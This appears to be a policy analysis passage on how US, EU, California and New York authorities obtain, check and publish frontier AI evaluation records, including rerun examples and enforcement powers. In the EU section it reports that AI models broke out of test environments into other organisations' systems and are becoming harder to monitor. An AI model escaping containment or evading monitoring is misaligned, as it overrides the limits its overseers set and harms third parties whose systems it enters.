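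Security is a more serious concern. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It had not chosen a storage method when it published the proposal. The confidentiality rule restrains officials but does not protect the data from hackers, and a single collection of security measures and dangerous test results from every leading American developer would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

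### What the government collected before the revocation

BIS sent a mandatory survey under the order on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It has confirmed that it received information this way, but the proposed rule does not name the companies or describe their test results. BIS also wrote that the threshold was higher than the training computation of "all or virtually all models in use", so the replies may have contained more plans than results from models above the threshold.

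President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A further order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. BIS does not appear to have finalized its rule, so it never bound anyone. No general federal duty to report test results has replaced it, though the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from individual companies and some states have their own laws. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a president could order another survey without a new law from Congress.

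### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government also obtained test results by running the tests itself. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, and CAISI (now CAISSI) tests them. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes a licensing regime, the two companies have made models available since 2024 and many other leading developers have since done the same.

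Under these agreements, government staff run tests themselves and can keep their own logs, whereas the Biden order had developers run the tests and report the results. This gives the government evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty or skill. However, government staff may have only a few weeks with a model that the developer has tested for months, and access to the model does not by itself give them the developer's findings.

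*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the agreements do not provide for public transparency about the testing. The agreements also did not cover every leading developer. CAISI has published some of its findings, but in June 2026 the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cited reports that the center had received instructions to stop. The letter shows the senator's concern but does not confirm the reports.

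### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 set a 60-day deadline for two projects (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

In a classified benchmarking process, federal agencies test how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

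The other is a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to those partners. The public may get the model later than the partners, though commentators often describe the period as 30 days before release.

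For example, if a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government could receive the model as early as 30 January, two months before the general release. The order sets no waiting period between the two releases.

The order does not require developers to submit their own test results or keep particular records. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, while the earlier Biden order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results. It also notes that the framework will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

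| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | CAISI's agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Results of its own red-team tests, safety measures, training plans | Access to major new models | Access to covered models |
| Who tests | The developer | CAISI, now CAISSI | Federal agencies, with classified benchmarks |
| Who receives the information | Commerce Department | CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
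| Binding on developers | The order led to a mandatory survey, but the proposed rule never took effect | No, developers agree to take part | No, according to its text |
| Publication of results | None by the government, with a narrow exception | No requirement | No requirement |

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the government acted over potential security concerns. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

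On 26 June, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners. It said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

These events are the basis for the argument that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Conner (2026) uses that description in the title of his Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. He makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. In his view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.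 No single step amounts to licensing, but the action against Anthropic served as a warning to other developers of what might happen if they refused a "voluntary" request.

However, the June order states that its section on models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, adds that the order cites no statute that could support licensing. The journal expects that courts would quickly block an attempt to require licensing without one. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the order as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate. In July, a White House official denied approving private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report. But the same report cites two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating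 which companies could use the latest models.

The text of the order cannot settle this dispute, because the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. The answer depends on what happens to a developer that turns down a request. The Anthropic case shows that the government can remove a model from the market at short notice, but not that it did so because Anthropic had refused to take part in testing. OpenAI's delay is better evidence for Conner's view, since the company changed its launch at the government's request and waited for approval to expand it. Both cases come from the same month, however, so they are limited evidence of how a permanent system would work.

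Outsiders cannot check the grounds for either decision, which is the more basic problem for anyone interested in evaluation records. A licensing law would normally specify what evidence applicants must submit and allow them to appeal. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the current process "almost vibes-based".

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by early August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Semafor reported that selected technology companies received a preview. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days and argued that testing frontier models ultimately requires a statute. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right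 asked for the text, but accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the AI testing framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to produce key documents, as The Information reported in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

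Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the list of documents attached to it. The government found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
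| Draft executive order of May 2026, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners for a covered model | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The listed messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government continued to clear partners for early access after the GPT-5.6 episode. It drew up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists it had received. Developers have therefore given the government written information about their customers, whether or not they have submitted any about their tests.

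Secrecy makes sense for the hacking benchmarks, since publishing the tasks could spoil the tests and help attackers. It is harder to justify for basic rules, such as what a developer must submit, how long agencies keep it and whether the developer can contest a result. The government says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might have to choose between the framework and pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The EU's Code allows a redaction in a Model Report only where national security law requires it, so a promise made under a voluntary framework would probably not justify one. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the documents.

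## Regulators' powers to request, check and rerun evaluations

The US government mostly depends on developers' cooperation to see how a model performed in tests. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require providers of general-purpose models to hand over their test records and let officials test the models. By early December it had sent developers at least two rounds of questions, but there was no public sign that it had used these powers to test a model.

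### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission four powers over these providers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Protection for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or after a substantiated request from the scientific panel | The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline |
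| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information received is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | The provider can offer commitments instead |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, a right to reply and review by the Court of Justice |

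The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests documents, access or measures. The Commission does not have to go through every step in order. For example, it can fine a provider without first testing its model.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). That information can include prompts and logs, which the Act does not list among the file's contents. In the earlier hacking example, officials could ask for all 200 transcripts, but if the developer never saved them, it could truthfully reply that it has none.

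A provider that ignores the Commission's first request risks a fine only if it also fails to answer a second, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For example, the Commission could fine a developer that was asked for every result of the hacking test but left out the run in which an earlier prompt scored 61 per cent, even if the model met all the Act's other requirements.

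The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, for example because the transcripts show that a tool crashed in many runs. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

The panel is a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Article 90 lets it send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert does not oblige the Office to test the model. The panel cannot itself demand records from a company, but it can ask the Commission to request them, and the Office then decides whether to make the request. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

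### What access officials can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and access to source code. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also list the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Officials can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

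The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, both of which can affect the score. If the developer's interface ran half as fast as it did in the original hacking test, the model would do only half as much work in its four hours and might fail tasks it could otherwise complete.

The Commission can protect an evaluation by requiring the provider to switch off any logging of officials' access. Officials can then use secret test questions without giving the provider a chance to train later models on them. However, the provider has no record of its own with which to dispute the result and has to rely on what the Commission shows it later.

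The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list compiled through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or award contracts through public procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

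### Measures, fines and the provider's defence

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and, for companies outside the EU, representatives. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can require risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. An alarming score in the developer's own Model Report is not enough, so the Office must be able to run its own tests even when the developer has honestly reported the problem. The first kind of measure also does not cover the duty in Article 55 to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a provider that tests such a model badly, and the wording on restriction and withdrawal does not require an evaluation.

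In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A provider might challenge such measures in court, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention them and the procedural rules are supposed to settle only details.

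A developer that refuses access for an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, so it cannot reduce its exposure by keeping officials out. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the provider names can normally see the unredacted documents on file, but must not pass them on. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents. The rules do not specify whether transcripts of officials' tests count as internal if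 the findings do not mention them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. If the developer in the example gives the Office misleading results on 1 March 2027, the developer could face a fine until March 2037. The developer's duty under the Code to keep a description of the tests ends in the same month.

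### Stronger powers over AI systems

The Omnibus gave the AI Office different powers over the AI systems it now supervises alone, such as a hiring tool made by the developer of its underlying model. Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* has the text. The Office can request information by simple request or by formal decision. A company only has to answer a formal decision, but it can be fined for giving a false answer to a simple request.

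Officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or documents during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, where appropriate, the police. To compel cooperation, the Office can charge the company up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, according to the text of the Omnibus published by the Future of Life Institute.

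The most useful addition for evaluation records is the power to order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly give the Office power to inspect premises or order retention for a general-purpose model. The Office could therefore order the developer of the hiring tool to keep its test logs, but it would have a weaker basis for ordering a company to keep logs from tests of the model alone. If officials found relevant records while inspecting the tool, they could apparently use them to supervise the model too, because the only restriction is that they use the information for the purposes of the AI Act.

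### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission began with the requests of 24 August 2026, which Mätzler reports were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft by people or AI. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

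Further requests followed in October, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. According to Uuk's November newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

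On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

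The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research activities. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies' best argument is that the incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved. That argument is weaker if the model was already on sale in the EU, or if the test was part of the risk assessment that the Act requires. A broad reading of the exemption would make it hard for the Office to examine how developers run their most dangerous tests, though the Office could still ask for the results once the model was on the market.

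The open letter on verifying developers' claims calls on the Commission to follow up its own requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time to judge the Commission's caution, especially since it generally has to show that a provider's answers are insufficient before it can test a model for compliance.

### National authorities and high-risk systems

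National market surveillance authorities, which check most high-risk systems, will have few test files to examine before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. The CV-screening firm only has to describe its 1,000 test applicants in the file, but the authority can demand the CVs and the recruiters' judgements and recalculate the results. General EU product law also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to use this power remotely. For example, an official could pose as an employer and send the tool new CVs.

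The authority can access source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For a CV tool, the authority may never need the code, because the tool's recommendations on carefully chosen CVs can reveal discrimination.

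If the authority cannot get information it needs about the general-purpose model inside a system, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, obtains documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a breach occurred, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*.

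The CV firm's test shows why a body might want this. The tool shortlisted 80 per cent of suitable men and 66 per cent of suitable women, but the test included only 130 suitable men and 70 suitable women. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 130 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 70) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 27 points. If the authority tested five times as many applicants and found the same gap, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 20 points, and the result would be much stronger evidence in a discrimination case.

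### Rerunning a reported score

An authority that doubts a score can repeat the test. In the hacking example, the Model Report states that the 400-billion-parameter model completed 110 of 200 tasks, or 55 per cent. Suppose the AI Office wants to check this in June 2028, 15 months after the model's release. It needs more than the report contains:

| Item | In the Model Report | Needed for a rerun |
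|---|---|---|
| Model version | Refusals removed by further training | The saved weights of that version |
| System prompt | The prompt for the version on sale | The exact text used in the test |
| Tools | Command line and web search | The code that connects them to the model, with software versions |
| Test items | 200 vulnerable computers, unpublished | Working copies of all 200 |
| Grader | A program that looks for a secret code | The program, and the rule for runs that crash |
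| Computing budget | One attempt, four hours | The model's speed and any limit on the text it can produce |

Officials might get closer to the reported score as they obtain more of these records:

| Attempt | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version on general sale | 12 | 6% |
| Version without refusals, no web search | 82 | 41% |
| Web search added, developer's first prompt | 92 | 46% |
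| Developer's final prompt | 106 | 53% |

The last attempt still falls two points short, but a model does not give identical answers every time. Suppose it has an even chance on 60 of the tasks and always gets the same result on the others. The standard error of the difference between two runs is then:

√(2 × 60 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

A gap of up to about five points would therefore be unsurprising, and officials would have no reason to doubt the developer's figure.

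If the developer deleted the version without refusals after the test, officials could repeat only the first attempt and would get 6 per cent. They could demand the weights of the version on sale and remove the refusals themselves, but this would create a different model. If that model scored 40 per cent, nobody could tell whether the developer had reported the wrong figure or the officials had done the further training less well than the developer. The Code does not expressly require signatories to keep a version they made only for a test.

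Web search causes a different problem, because the internet will contain newer hacking guides and tools in June 2028 than in early 2027. The original transcripts would at least show which pages the model used.

An authority needs to rerun an evaluation only to check whether the developer's report was accurate. To find out whether the model is dangerous now, officials can design a new test with current tools and secret tasks, and the new score need not match the old one.

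### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most industries, so it can investigate AI companies without an AI-specific law. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

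The agency is concerned with unfair or deceptive practices, so test records matter to it mainly as evidence of what a company knew. If a developer advertised that its model "always refuses" to help hackers, an internal test in which the released version completed 6 per cent of hacking tasks would be evidence that the claim was false.

The FTC can use testimony to fill gaps in the documents. For example, it can ask an executive under oath why the team stopped work on its prompts after three weeks. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act provide for documents, information and access to the model, but not for sworn testimony. However, the FTC may find little to examine, because no general federal rule specifies what a developer must record about its tests. It also has no express equivalent of the European Commission's right to run its own evaluation of a model.

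### What limits the checks

The AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when enforcement began, cannot rerun every test. The hacking test takes up to 800 hours, so 30 evaluations of that size would take up to 24,000 hours of running time for a single model. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing bill, and the procedural rules do not specify who pays it. For the AI systems that it alone supervises, the Office can recover all its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

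National authorities may have even less capacity. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news site Yicai.

Outside experts can help the Commission, but the people best able to test an advanced model have often worked under contract for a developer recently. The rules require the Commission to consider such contracts but do not ban them. If the Commission is too strict, it would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, but leniency would give the provider grounds to challenge the result.

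Delay also makes officials' work harder, because developers regularly replace their models and it is expensive to keep running a version that customers no longer use. The Office can ask for access to an old version only if the developer still has it.

The procedural rules do not list trade secrecy as a reason for refusing access, and they require experts to keep what they see confidential and to maintain suitable security. Developers still have a legitimate worry about copies of their weights, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Officials could reduce this risk by running their tests on the developer's own computers, so that the weights do not have to leave them.

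Finally, the Office can ask only about tests and incidents it knows about. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a company blog post. The Office now has a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, in addition to its whistleblower tool. The recruitment firm could use that channel if the model's developer refused to give it the test information it needed.

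## What regulators receive and what the public sees

In the EU, officials receive a detailed Model Report, and the AI Office can ask the developer for more if the report leaves questions unanswered. The public sees only what the developer chooses or is required to publish, which may include a summary of the report. California and New York instead require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and ask for only a few confidential reports.

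### One hacking test under the EU rules

In the earlier example, the 400-billion-parameter model completed 55 per cent of 200 hacking tasks without its safeguards and 6 per cent with them. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the information thins out as follows:

| In the developer's records | AI Office | Business customers | Public summary, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of all 200 runs | At least five random samples, more on request | No | No |
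| Scores of 55% and 6% | Yes | Perhaps, in answer to a question | A high-level description |
| Scores with earlier prompts | Those relevant to the risk | No | No |
| The tasks and the scoring program | A description | No | No |
| Two bypasses that an outside team found | Covered under the limits of the safeguards | No | The developer may remove them |
| Safety margin and reasons for release | Yes | No | No minimum content |
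| Plans for the next six months | An outline | No | The developer may remove them |

The last column depends on Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter. The European Commission's text requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to mark or explain what they removed, and the measure sets no date for publication.

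A summary of the hacking test could therefore read:

> We tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks. Without safeguards it showed considerable ability, but below the level at which we restrict sales. Our safeguards greatly reduce this ability, and we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

A reader could not tell from this that the model would have reached the restricted level if the developer had chosen the wider of the two safety margins discussed earlier.

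Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgement and can argue that the AI Office and the outside evaluators already have the information they need. The Office could reply that signatories must interpret every measure under the Code in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Signatories must also consider relevant information about similar models, and much of the information about other companies' models is available only if those companies publish it.

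CSET criticised the measure when the Code came out, arguing that such limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny. A provider does not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require a provider that has not signed the Code to publish test results.

### Confidentiality and requests for documents

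Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The Code confirms that the article covers everything signatories send to the AI Office under the safety chapter. The article does not restrict developers, who remain free to publish their own results.

A separate EU regulation from 2001 lets anyone living in the EU request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

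If a journalist requested the Model Report on the hacking model, the Commission could withhold the two bypasses on security grounds and the six-month plans as commercially sensitive. Withholding the score of 55 per cent would be harder to justify, because the score reveals little about how the developer built the model. But if the Office were investigating the developer, it might refuse the whole request for now.

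Test results that a company gives to an EU body are not automatically secret. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report over the objections of the drug's maker, PTC Therapeutics. AI developers can also rely on the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act, but how these rules fit with the 2001 regulation on public access to EU documents is unsettled. That regulation covers only documents the Commission holds, so a journalist could not use it to obtain transcripts that remain in the developer's files.

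### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The 400-billion-parameter model falls below that threshold, as it did under the Biden order, so we will assume from here on that the developer trained it on enough extra text to exceed it.

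The enacted text, State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every developer of such a model to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also include summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
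- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took under their published safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, and serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It is narrower than the EU's list, and tests for large-scale manipulation or for how much a model helps a human hacker could fall outside it.

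For the hacking test, the developer might publish:

> We assessed whether the model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. It completed 55 per cent of 200 tasks without safeguards and 6 per cent as released. An outside firm tested the model for four weeks. We have removed the firm's description of two bypasses, because publishing it would help attackers.

California does not require developers to publish the percentages, so the vaguer EU summary, with a sentence added about the outside firm, might also satisfy its law. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published only the 6 per cent figure and implied that the model had little ability to hack could violate that prohibition.

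The last sentence of the example follows the law's rule on redactions. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not clearly cover facts that the developer never put in its summary, so a short report could omit more information than a long, redacted one while explaining less about what it omits.

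Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries, like reports of serious incidents, are exempt from California's public records law, whereas the EU regulation lets a requester argue for disclosure case by case. The EU's AI Office may have no Model Report on a model used only internally, because the deadline for that report depends on the model's release. For models on sale, California receives nothing comparable to the Model Report.

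### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Descriptions of the 2025 version are out of date. The codified text in the State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* takes effect on 1 January 2027.

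New York's rules on transparency reports and redactions match California's almost word for word, so one document could satisfy both states. The main differences are in enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. Every two years, these developers must give the office a statement of their ownership and contacts.

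The amended text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts summaries of internal risk assessments "pursuant to section 1421" from freedom-of-information requests, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. A requester could try to use the mismatch to obtain them, although it seems clear that the legislature meant to exempt them.

| | EU Code's safety chapter | California | New York |
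|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Test results for the authority | Full Model Report for each model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Test results for the public | A summary if necessary | A summary for each new model | A summary for each new model |
| Deadline for publication | None | Release of the model | Release of the model |
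| Reasons for redactions | Not required | Required | Required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | Fines under the AI Act | Civil penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York can penalize a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework. The penalties are small for a company with revenue in the billions. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, but it applies to breaches of the AI Act, which does not itself require the public summary.

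### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal law could replace these state laws, but Congress rejected two attempts in 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress then declined to include a similar ban in a defence bill.

President Trump followed with an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order cannot override a state law on its own. A federal task force would have to win in court, and one argument it could make is that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Manatt considers such arguments fragile or untested. US courts often allow states to make companies disclose facts about their products, and a test score is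 such a fact. The argument may be stronger against making a company disclose its conclusion that a risk is acceptable, which is closer to an opinion.

A June 2026 House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The related FRONTIER Act would set a single national standard with model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to its sponsors' press release on Capitol Releases. Developers would still have to document their models, but under federal rules. A Senate draft reported in September would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

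### What public reports contain

Evidence on compliance is limited, because California's law has applied for only 11 months and New York's does not apply yet. The evidence on public test reports in general is better. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to draw up a list of what a report should contain. They turned part of that list into automatic checks and applied them to about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

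| What they measured | Finding |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Settings given where a developer and an outsider reported on the same test | 0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
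| Cases with several reporting organisations in which scores differed by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The settings include the prompt template, the temperature and the limit on answer length. The last two findings matter most to someone reading a single score. Almost no scores have a second source, and when one does, the two reported values differ noticeably about half the time.

These figures probably overstate the gaps somewhat. Reuel and colleagues took their data from a community database and from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, so a setting that a company mentioned deep in a long report could count as missing. They also covered benchmarks of every kind, not specifically tests for dangerous abilities. The review that CSET cited in 2025 found that fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities.

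SB 53 would not close these gaps even if every developer obeyed it, because the summary of results it requires does not have to include the prompt, the temperature or the number of attempts. NIST's draft template for public documentation has fields for evaluation, but they are optional.

### Arguments over publication

Some test details would help attackers. A transcript of a model breaking into a company network is close to a set of instructions, and a description of a bypass shows readers how to get past the safeguards. This justifies withholding both, but not the number of tasks, the time limit or the score. Criminals might use published scores to choose a model, but they can also compare the models on sale by trying them.

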